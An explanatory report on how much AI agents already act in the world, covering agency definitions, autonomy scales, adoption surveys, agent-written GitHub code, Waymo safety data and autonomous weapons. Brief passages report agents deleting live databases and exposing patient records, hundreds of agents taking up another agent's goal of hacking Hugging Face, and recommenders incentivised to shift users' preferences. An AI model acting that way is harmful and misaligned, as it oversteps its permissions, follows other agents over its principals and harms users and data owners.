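# Whether AI systems with influence over the world already exist, and how fast their capabilities are growing

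## What counts as an AI system with influence over the world

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software for work that used to need human intelligence, such as reading, writing, recognising images and planning. For most of the public, AI since 2022 has meant chatbots, which answer a question and stop. A growing number of AI systems also change software, spend money, drive cars and run experiments, often with nobody approving each step. Judging where the technology stands in late 2026 therefore requires knowing whether such systems already have influence over the world and how fast their capabilities are growing. Whether they have influence depends heavily on what counts, so the definitions come first.

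### From model to agent

A modern AI system is built around a model, a large neural network trained on text and other data that takes an input and produces an output. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls such a model a stateless inference engine. It maps a prompt to a response and, in its basic form, keeps no memory of the exchange.

A tool is a function that the model can call to interact with systems outside itself. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools, such as web search, read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

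An AI agent is a model connected to tools, given a goal and run in a loop, so that it can take a series of actions towards the goal without step-by-step instructions. In each turn of the loop, the model receives the goal and the latest observations and produces an action, such as a command to run. A tool carries out the action, and the result becomes a new observation. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal or something stops it. Foster describes an agent that watches a company's cloud servers. When it detects an anomaly, it may run diagnostic tools, rent extra computing capacity or roll back a recent change, in a sequence that nobody has written down in advance.

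This usage is not universal. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) argues that the word is now used too loosely to be useful. But official usage is now similar to the usage here. The definition in the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* covers systems that sense their surroundings and act on them somewhat independently, using tools when a goal requires it.

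Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing or approving it. Stein contrasts voice assistants such as Alexa, which ask the user for input at most steps, with coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which can carry out many steps from one instruction. Reach is the range of accounts, money, machines, code and people that a system has access to and can affect. It comes mostly from tools. In Stein's example, ChatGPT cannot open a user's Google Drive until the user enables a tool that gives it access. Reach is also different from permission. Foster points out that an agent that can delete a database may have no authority to do so for its current goal, and that ordinary access controls check single operations, not whether an operation suits the goal.

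Influence means the changes that a system actually brings about. A system can have enormous reach but no influence because nobody has switched it on. Capability is distinct from both. Researchers mostly measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is evidence of what a model can do in a test, but it doesn't show how people allow the model to be used.

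### Acting and advising

An AI system can change the world by acting, as when it sends a payment or rewrites a program, or by advising, as when a person follows a chatbot's answer. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) includes this difference in a scale of "efficacy" from 0 to 5. A system with an intermediate degree of control scores 2 in a simulated environment, 3 in a "mediated" one (where a human has to turn its output into an effect) and 4 in a physical one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer these numbers as rough heuristics. The scale leaves a gap for actions such as a bank transfer made by software, which is neither physical nor mediated by a person. In this report, such a transfer counts as acting because the money moves whether or not anyone reads the output.

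AI systems can influence the world by advising people. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But it also cites another experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

This report still focuses mainly on systems that act, because people can check or ignore advice before acting on it. When a person changes jobs after talking to a chatbot, the chatbot is one cause among many, and the evidence is usually the person's own report, which may be misremembered. When an agent deletes a file, no one else did it, and there may be a log entry. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that chatbots often cause harm when users act on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly.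 Action tools also account for a growing share of tool use, rising in Stein's data from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

### The four marks of agency

The AI Agent Index is a catalogue of 30 prominent agent products. To decide what to include, its compilers drew on earlier work, including a 2023 paper by Chan, Salganik and colleagues. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* treats agency as a matter of degree. In its account, a system has more agency the less its designers specify how to reach the goal, the more directly it affects the world, the more it behaves as if it had an objective, and the further ahead it plans. On this view, many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because they affect only the product in front of them.

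The Index turns such ideas into four criteria with practical thresholds, none of them high, and a product must meet all four. For autonomy, it must make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user. For goal complexity, it must break a high-level objective such as "make money" into subgoals, which in practice means it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. For interaction with an environment, it must be able to change things as well as converse, so it needs write access to a computer and the ability to choose among tools. For generality, it must handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

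Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four well-known systems from 0 to 5 on nearly the same criteria, but they use efficacy in place of interaction with an environment.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
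| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car has the highest efficacy of the four but a low score for generality, because all it does is drive. The Index would exclude it for being confined to one domain. The marks therefore identify general-purpose software agents, and a system that lacks one of the marks can still have a great deal of influence. The Index's separate "impact" criteria track prominence rather than effects. A product meets them through search volume, the developer's valuation or the developer's membership of certain industry groups.

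### The five levels of autonomy

For autonomy alone, the Index uses a finer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the role left to the user. The paper keeps the model, tools and request the same across levels to show that only the design changes. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and the car industry's levels of driving automation are a better-known descendant.

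| Level and user's role | How the request goes | Example system (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises on demand | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2, collaborator | User and agent edit a plan together and divide the work; the user can take over at any time | OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser |
| 3, consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, asking for preferences; the user can request changes but not take control | Google's Gemini Deep Research |
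| 4, approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off on a consequential step | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5, observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read the activity log or press an off switch | Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft |

A Minecraft-playing agent ranks at the top of the scale, which shows that a high level of autonomy does not imply much capability or reach. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that runs all day in the background with no supervision but has only a calculator as a tool. It would be very autonomous and nearly harmless. A highly capable agent that must ask before every action would rank at the bottom of the scale.

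One product can also occupy several levels. Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chat at level 1 and ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for the user, at levels 2 to 4. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate business tasks, work at levels 1 to 3 while a customer is setting them up and at level 5 once events such as a database change trigger them. Levels 4 and 5 are hard to separate in practice if the person approving an agent's actions stops paying attention and approves everything. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click. Their "user" can also be another AI agent, so approval by the user is not always approval by a person.

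### A five-part test

These scales describe types of system. Judging influence means asking about a particular system in a particular place:

1. What can it touch?
2. What may it do without a person's approval?
3. At what scale does it operate?
4. What has it actually changed?
5. Can anyone undo the change?

The question about actual change matters most, because the answers on reach and approval establish only what could happen. It is also the hardest to answer, since it requires logs, incident reports or experiments, while the others mostly require documentation. How much a change matters depends on its scale and reversibility, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel name as possible additions to their efficacy scale.

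A thermostat has a small and harmless influence over the world. It controls one heating system in one building without needing approval, and anyone can reverse its effect on the temperature by turning a dial. But it hardly counts as an AI agent, and *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) shows why. If a thermostat's output is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it turns on the cooling whenever the temperature drops, chilling the room it was meant to warm. It holds its target temperature only while the setup around it stays the same. A system that kept succeeding after such rewiring would need some model of what each mechanism does.

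A social media recommender, the software that chooses which posts a person sees, is a much harder case. It can only order items on a screen, but it does so for a large part of humanity. Facebook alone had almost three billion users when Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023. Nobody approves individual rankings. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the actual effects of such a system, which randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The sample was 4,965 people, according to Nature Asia. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction, though Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on partisanship.

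Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had found that turning the algorithm off had no political effect. The X study suggests that turning it off doesn't reverse changes in opinion it has already caused, which could explain the earlier results. In the X study, those changes persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. Exposure to the algorithm also changed which accounts people followed, and a chronological feed keeps showing those accounts.

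A recommender therefore has large, measured and partly lasting influence, but it is less clear that it is an agent. Some recommenders are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results over time without specifying how to get them. Chan and colleagues warn that such training creates an incentive to change users' preferences, because changed users may be easier to keep engaged. Levine adds that if the operator measures success by time on the platform, content that leaves people angry or misinformed can score well. This is goal-directed behaviour of a sort, but every effect depends on a person reading a post, and the system cannot pick up a new tool or take on a different task. It therefore fails the Index's criteria for interaction and generality. Recommenders belong, as a borderline case, in the category of influence by advising, though advising at sufficient scale can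 have more influence than a good deal of acting.

A coding agent working on a company's servers can access whatever its credentials allow, which may include the program that customers use, the database behind it and the account that pays for computing. Its configuration determines what it may do without approval. Command-line coding agents in the Index ask for confirmation before editing files or running commands, but Claude Code has a setting, with "dangerously" in its name, that skips these requests. The agent's actions can affect the company and everyone who depends on it. Stein also points out that many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model can appear in all the agents that use it at once.

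As for effect, Stein reports that mistakes by agents in live use have deleted working databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Reversibility varies with the action. A programmer can restore an earlier version of the code in minutes, but a deleted database can be recovered only if somebody kept a copy, and exposed medical records can't be made private again. On any sensible reading, the coding agent has influence by acting, though these incidents prove it only for particular deployments.

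### Loose and strict definitions

A loose enough definition makes the question trivial. Under the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, anything counts as an agent if it can be described as sensing its surroundings and doing something that affects them. This includes thermostats and automated trading software, which was already moving markets decades ago. Under this definition, some AI systems clearly have influence over the world, but that doesn't show what has changed.

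Foster draws the line between executing a policy and generating one. A trading program carries out strategies that analysts devised, while an agent built on a modern model works out a course of action that did not exist before someone stated the goal. Foster acknowledges that older planning software also generated plans, as a spacecraft system called Remote Agent did a quarter of a century ago. Foster replies that engineers had first given that planner an explicit description of the possible states and of what each action would do, whereas today's agents have to find out while acting what a tool does and whether its effects are reversible. Foster concedes that this is a difference of degree, but it matters in practice because engineers can inspect a fixed policy before deployment and cannot inspect a plan that does not exist yet. This middle reading, in which the agent devises the steps but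 the goal may come from someone else, is the useful one for judging influence.

A strict definition also requires the system to have long-term goals of its own. Levine's scale of agency runs from thermostats through chess engines to humans, who choose goals, revise them and pursue them for years. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve their top score for goal complexity for systems that generate their own goals without limit, and none of their four systems gets it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This is compatible with the Index listing products at level 5, because that level means only that the design gives the user no way to step in during a task. Full autonomy in the strict sense means handling every task without oversight. Staufer and colleagues say explicitly that by "autonomy" they mean automation, not independent volition.

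In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Levine notes that the goal came from another AI agent rather than a human. Each agent therefore got the goal from outside itself, but the goal originated within the group, so whether it was the system's "own" depends on whether the system is a single agent or the whole group.

More observation may not settle it. Levine points to a result showing that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its beliefs about the world from behaviour alone, because many pairings of the two produce the same behaviour. An agent that keeps a server running might have uptime as its goal, or it might want to pass an inspection and believe that inspectors check uptime.

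## Counting the software agents in use

Nobody keeps a complete register of AI agents, so researchers have to estimate how many are in use by combining product catalogues, business surveys and the traces that agents leave in their work. These sources use different units. A catalogue lists ChatGPT Agent once however many people use it, and a survey counts a company once however many agents it runs. Records of computer code come closer to measuring influence because they count pieces of work, but they cover only programming.

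### The AI Agent Index

The most detailed catalogue is the 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, published in February 2026. Staufer and colleagues used AI search tools to find 95 candidates, compared their list with other catalogues and consulted two experts on the Chinese market. To be included, a product had to have the four marks of agency and some prominence, be open to the public, work without programming and handle general-purpose tasks. Thirty products qualified at the cut-off date of 31 December 2025.

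Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all, including the underlying model, the approvals an agent needs and the safety tests its developer has run. They used public documents and, where possible, demonstrations, but did not test the agents. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The entries therefore mostly reflect what developers choose to publish. The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, but this doesn't prove that none exists, since a company may run safety tests without describing them publicly.

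Of the 30 products, 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. This shows the market is young, but it is weak evidence of how fast the market is growing. Any list of software on sale at the end of 2025 would contain mostly recent products, because older products that failed are no longer sold.

Autonomy varies by type of product. On the five-level scale, where level 5 is the most autonomous, the Index gives these ranges:

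| Type of agent | Number in the Index | Usual autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, such as Claude or Manus | 12 | Levels 1 to 3 |
| Browser, such as Perplexity's Comet | 5 | Levels 4 to 5 |
| Enterprise, such as Salesforce's Agentforce | 13 | Levels 1 to 2 during set-up, 3 to 5 once running |

Comet carries out a user's request without asking for approval along the way. These levels describe how the products are designed, and customers may use the products more cautiously.

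According to the AI Agent Index, 13 of the 30 agents have the highest levels of autonomy, and developers have disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Many developers publish tests of the underlying model, but an agent's planning, memory and tools can produce dangerous behaviour that a test of the model alone would miss. Staufer and colleagues found no sign of third-party testing for 23 of the 30 products. Almost all of the 30 run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

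The 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index listed 67 systems, and the 2025 edition listed 30. The 2024 edition had broader criteria and included a number of systems built by academic groups, while the 2025 edition covers fewer products in more depth and leaves out specialised ones. The drop therefore doesn't mean that agents became rarer. The compilers kept only nine fields unchanged between the two editions, so a growth rate calculated from them would be meaningless. In June 2026 the 2025 edition was still the latest on the index's website, and it doesn't include products launched in 2026.

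### Official statistics on businesses

National statistics offices have the most representative samples of businesses, but most of them measure the use of AI in general rather than agents specifically. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* cites Eurostat's figure of 20% for EU businesses with ten or more employees in 2025. Britain's Office for National Statistics found that 35% of businesses of that size used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023.

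None of these figures measures how many businesses use agents. The ONS breaks AI use down into large language models, image processing, robotics and a few other technologies, with no category for agents. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) has a category called "virtual agents or chat bots", which covers 28% of the businesses that use AI, or about 5% of all businesses. A chatbot that gives opening hours and an agent that issues refunds would both count. Statistics Canada plans to publish new statistics on business use of AI from 2027.

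*AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. But the interviews took place between February and May 2025, before many current products existed. The interviewers also spoke to the person in charge of technology, who may not know what other employees are using. The 1% is best treated as a starting point from which use has since grown.

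Estimates of AI use can differ widely even for the same country. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared a Census Bureau estimate that 18% of American firms used AI in December 2025 with an estimate of 78% from an Atlanta Fed survey a month earlier. The first counts every firm equally, while the second weights firms by their number of employees. TechInformed attributes the gap to firm size, since firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but 56.2% of employment.

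That can only be part of the explanation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, applies both methods to the same survey, and weighting by employment raises the share from 18% to only 32%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from who answers and what they are asked about. The ONS notes that high estimates tend to come from asking senior executives whether their firm uses any AI at all, while low estimates tend to come from asking about direct use in particular parts of the business. EIG (2026), an American policy research group, adds that people may not realise their specialised software contains AI. The same problems apply to counting agents, and respondents may also disagree about what an agent is.

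### Private surveys on agents

Private surveys include questions specifically about agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. It defines agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously, which would exclude an ordinary chatbot. Among organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% were "scaling" agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share was 22%, almost unchanged from a year earlier.

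Another 33% of the large organisations were only experimenting with agents or running pilots. Including them would put the share of large organisations using agents at 73%, but nearly half of that group would have only trials. Scaling is also usually narrow, as no more than 12% of all respondents reported it in any single function, such as IT or marketing.

In other surveys, the numbers shrink quickly as the questions become stricter. PYMNTS, a business news and research company, studied large American companies in November 2026. Inc. Russia reports on the consultancy Deloitte's survey of 501 executives, and Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* describes a Tata Consultancy Services survey of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries.

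| What respondents reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses agentic AI | 89% | PYMNTS |
| Large organisation is at least experimenting with agents | 73% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Large organisation is scaling agents in at least one function | 40% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Company would let agents complete tasks, with approval or independently | 20% | PYMNTS |
| Company uses several agents in a coordinated way at scale | 15% | Inc. Russia, on Deloitte |
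| Company lets agents decide without a person across several functions | 10% | Sostav, on Tata |

The samples differ, so the wording of the questions does not explain every drop in the table. But the 89% and the 20% come from the same PYMNTS study. It also found that 78% of companies would limit agents to reading company directories, which would let the agents advise people but not act.

A survey of 3,600 managers at companies with revenue above $500 million, reported in Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), seems to contradict this picture. More than half said their teams' AI systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. However, the question covered five kinds of AI, including robotic process automation, which is mostly software that repeats fixed steps and so doesn't count as an agent.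 Help Net Security also notes that the managers described what they believed was running. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility or control, or losing track of what their agents had permission to do, and such companies can't count their own agents accurately.

Consultancies such as McKinsey, Deloitte and Tata also sell AI services, so they have a reason to present adoption as widespread. Staufer and colleagues warn of conflicts of interest and hype in such estimates. The incentive to sell AI is a weaker explanation for the low figures in these surveys, which are less useful for that purpose.

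### Code written by agents

Programming offers the best direct evidence of scale because programmers keep a record of every change. Many store their projects on GitHub, where a proposal to add changes to a project is called a pull request. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), found that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The September total was 110 million, about six times the March number.

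A first draft can be anything from a finished program to something a person later rewrites, but projects accept most of these drafts. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), 90% of the pull requests that agents started in September were merged into a project within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the others. In February, the agents' rate was slightly lower than the rate for the others. @IT also reports that 55% of monthly users of GitHub's assistant, Copilot, now use its agent features, up from 35% a year earlier.

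GitHub's figures also allow a rough check on how much agent work goes undetected. If the 110 million pull requests that agents started in September were six times the March number, agents started about 18 million in March. That was 17% of the total, which implies about 108 million pull requests overall, 90 million of them with no sign of an agent. In September, agents' share was just over 40%, which implies a total of up to 275 million, with up to 165 million showing no sign of an agent. The apparently human part therefore grew by as much as four-fifths in six months. New users may account for some of this growth, but people typing code by hand are unlikely to account for all of it. The rest probably includes agent work that GitHub failed to detect and simpler automation, although GitHub excludes the bots it can identify.

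A second set of records roughly supports the March figure. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who analysed work records from more than 700 software companies. By March 2026, 95% of the companies had introduced coding agents, but agents made only 10.8% of merge requests, another name for pull requests. The share of companies with agents is therefore a poor measure of how much work agents do, since people still made about nine-tenths of the merge requests. GitHub's 17% for the same month covers hobbyists and new projects as well as established companies, so its higher figure is not surprising.

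Outsiders find fewer agents on GitHub than GitHub itself does. Amplifying (2026), which publishes a daily index of coding agents, examined the 1,990 most recent public pull requests at the start of December and found public signs of an agent in 17.8%. The margin of sampling error is about two percentage points, far too small to explain the gap with GitHub's 40%. Amplifying had found signs of agents in 21% of a sample of 600 in August, but the apparent decline could easily be due to chance at these sample sizes.

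Khosravani and Mockus (2026) show in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* why outside counts come out low. They searched an archive of more than 180 million projects for four kinds of trace. Some agents commit under their own account, some add a signature to the message that describes a change, and some add a tag to the programmer's name. Others commit under the programmer's identity and leave only a configuration file of instructions for the agent. In an October 2025 snapshot of the archive, searching for Claude Code's own account found 28,154 commits. Searching for signatures as well raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many. This total is still a minimum because it leaves out commits that carry no trace, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

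The count also depends on the type of record used. OpenAI's Codex appears mostly in pull requests and Claude Code mostly in commits, so counting only pull requests misses 79% of the projects in which Khosravani and Mockus found Claude Code commits. Counting configuration files can cause overcounting, since a project may contain one that nobody uses. Of the projects with Claude configuration files in April 2026, 63.6% also had commits by Claude.

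Researchers can instead count the projects that agents have worked on. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that between 15.85% and 22.60% of 129,134 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents. But *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) found that such projects range from those with a handful of agent commits to those where agents helped write most of the code. The share of projects that have adopted agents is therefore a poor measure of the share of code that agents help write.

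GitHub's spending on equipment is a useful cross-check because it doesn't depend on anyone labelling the code correctly. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) reports that the company added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage during the year to meet demand that it attributes to agents. This expansion makes it hard to dismiss the growth as an artefact of better detection, though it doesn't show the agents' exact share.

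### Agents on the web

Agents that browse the web are harder to count because many look like human users. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents have developers who publish stable identifiers and network addresses that websites can use to recognise them. Six agents identify themselves to websites as the ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets websites verify where they came from.

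A website's own count of agent visits is a minimum because it misses agents in disguise, and the number missed is unknown. Published figures for "AI traffic" can overstate agent use if they include crawlers, which are programs that copy pages for search engines or for training models. A crawler that reads a million pages may add more visits than all the agents booking tickets on a site, yet it changes nothing there. An accurate estimate of agent traffic would have to exclude crawlers and allow for disguised agents, and few websites can do either reliably.

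### Errors in both directions

Catalogues of AI agents overcount when they include products that are loosely labelled as agents. AIAgentsList.com, one of the lists that Staufer and colleagues used as a check, contains more than 600 products described as agentic, 20 times as many as the Index. Some of these are probably chatbots or fixed automation relabelled as agents. Others may be real agents that are too obscure or specialised for the Index, so the difference between the two lists doesn't show how many products have been relabelled. A buyer or researcher can use the Index's four criteria to check whether a particular product is an agent.

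Private use, by contrast, leads to undercounting. The developers of seven of the 30 products have published the code that runs the agent, so anyone can run a copy without telling them. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, attracted wide attention in early 2026, just after the Index's cut-off date. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's product chief, told Inc. Russia's readers that technically skilled people adopted it quickly while others found it too complicated. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home to manage email would not appear in a business survey or in GitHub's records.

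The largest omission may be the agents that AI companies use internally. The Index deliberately excludes internal products, and Staufer and colleagues describe the systems that leading developers run internally as much more opaque than those on sale. These companies can use models before release and have unusually easy access to computing power. A developer running thousands of agents on its own research would count as a single business in a survey, and the Index would not include those agents.

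## Counting AI systems that drive, fight, trade and prescribe

Driverless taxis, weapons, trading programs and an app that prescribes acne cream appear in neither GitHub's records nor the AI Agent Index. But their actions affect people's bodies, wars and financial markets, so the five-part test applies to them too. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Driverless taxis

The largest driverless taxi operator in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Robotaxis in den USA* (2026) reports that Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas, with about 4,000 cars and about 500,000 paid rides a week. Tesla carries paying passengers with no driver on board in eight areas. Amazon's Zoox, which has about 50 vehicles without steering wheels, charges for rides only in Las Vegas. These counts exclude services with a safety driver or attendant on board, such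 as Tesla's in San Francisco. Companies in China also run driverless taxis, so the worldwide totals are higher.

Waymo says little about how many cars it has in each city, but an outside estimate supports the total. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg breakdown from September that lists more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The ten largest fleets total at least 3,600 cars, not counting cities with only dozens.

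The figure for rides is probably out of date. Waymo announced 500,000 weekly rides at the end of March, when it served ten cities, and *Robotaxis in den USA* notes that the published number has not changed since, although the service has spread to five more. Demand could have stalled, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports state regulator data showing about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. If the national total were still 500,000, California would have about 70% of the rides with only slightly more than half of the cars. Californian cars may be busier than the rest, but Waymo has also likely not updated its milestone. In October, UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles* gave the company's figure as "more than 500,000", which is compatible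 with a much higher number.

Growth has also been uneven. Waymo's rides in California fell by 3% between the second and third quarters of 2026, a period in which the company kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Rides are a better measure of use than miles, because 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter were without a passenger.

Crashes per mile are not directly comparable between automated cars and human drivers, because American rules require operators of automated vehicles to report any physical contact with a vehicle, a person or property, whereas people rarely tell the police about a scraped bumper. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, therefore read the federal reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars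 crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard. The researchers then compared Waymo's rate with that of human drivers in the same places and years.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the two rates, which allow a worked example:

- Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, or about 64 crashes.
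- Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, which would be about 203 crashes over the same distance.
- The reduction is 1 − 1.28/4.06, or 68%.

Because Waymo's rate is based on only 64 crashes, chance alone could move it by about a quarter in either direction, to between 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles, which is still far below the human rate. The results for individual cities are less certain and vary more. ConsumerAffairs reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin.

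The IIHS found an 81% reduction in crashes that cause injuries. Waymo's own analysis covers far more driving, 271 million miles through June 2026, and found a reduction of 82%, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The agreement is reassuring, although the IIHS study also depends on mileage figures that Waymo volunteers. Other companies don't have to publish comparable figures, so nobody can calculate the same rate for them.

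The Californian regulator counts any contact, however minor, as a collision, so Hubbard's figure of 6.0 Waymo collisions per million miles in the third quarter isn't directly comparable with the human rate of 4.06. If 22% of those collisions were serious enough for a police report, the rate would be about 1.3, almost the same as in the IIHS study. This is only a rough check, because the 22% comes from a different set of crashes.

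Some critics cited by Infobae object that the comparison sets new cars full of expensive sensors against an average human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that the results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to the claim that the software drives better than an attentive person in an equally good car. It matters less for judging influence, since a pedestrian who avoids injury benefits regardless of which component prevented it. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, complains that aggregate safety figures understate traffic jams, minor incidents and odd cases. These are also effects on the world, and crash rates don't measure most of them.

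The cars sometimes need human help. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car, or about four for every 100 rides. That is one such stop every 206 miles, and less than one per car per day. The count does not show how much the staff decided at each stop, which could range from confirming a route to solving a problem that the car could not. Between these stops, the cars brake and steer without anyone's approval. People also limit where the cars drive. Waymo decided to stop using freeways, and California's regulator had to approve its expansion to 18 counties.

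### Weapons that choose their own targets

An armed drone may fly itself to an area while an operator watches the camera, picks a target and gives the order to fire. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) explains that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does not count this as an autonomous weapon, because a person still decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon selects a particular target and attacks it after a person activates the system. That person may know what kind of target it will attack without knowing whom it will hit, or when.

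Automatic navigation is common and well documented, and so is a limited form of target recognition. A drone with this feature keeps following a target that an operator has chosen, even after jamming cuts the radio link. Some weapons can also fire without a person approving each shot. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since around 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, because a human gunner would often be too slow. But it is a defensive gun fixed to a ship, and it usually fires at machines.

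Evidence that weapons choose human targets by themselves is much weaker. In 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya described drones programmed to attack without a data link to their operators, but it did not establish that a drone had selected and killed anyone on its own. Al Bayan cites a Reuters report that parties to the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East use weapons that rely on AI to varying degrees, which covers both software that only steers and software that decides to strike. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the Stop Killer Robots campaign, warns in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the technology is already on battlefields, but she does not say how many strikes, if any, happened without a human decision.

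Outsiders may be unable to count autonomous attacks. Video of a strike looks much the same whether an operator or a program picked the target, and armies have reasons to keep secret the logs that would show which one did. Manufacturers may exaggerate what their weapons do alone, while governments may prefer to stress human control. It is therefore reasonable to say that weapons with autonomous functions are in use, but not to give a number of autonomous attacks comparable to Waymo's number of rides.

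Governments have discussed rules for these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, but the agreement does not ban anything. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will prepare the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

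About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Al Bayan reports that the three consider existing humanitarian law sufficient. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents could block a stronger mandate. Yeni Şafak reports that some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument, so the text commits them to "develop" one.

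Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the outcome was a significant achievement and that a binding treaty remained possible. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the effort to establish rules has run aground. Both descriptions fit the outcome, which is a mandate to write a text whose legal force is undecided.

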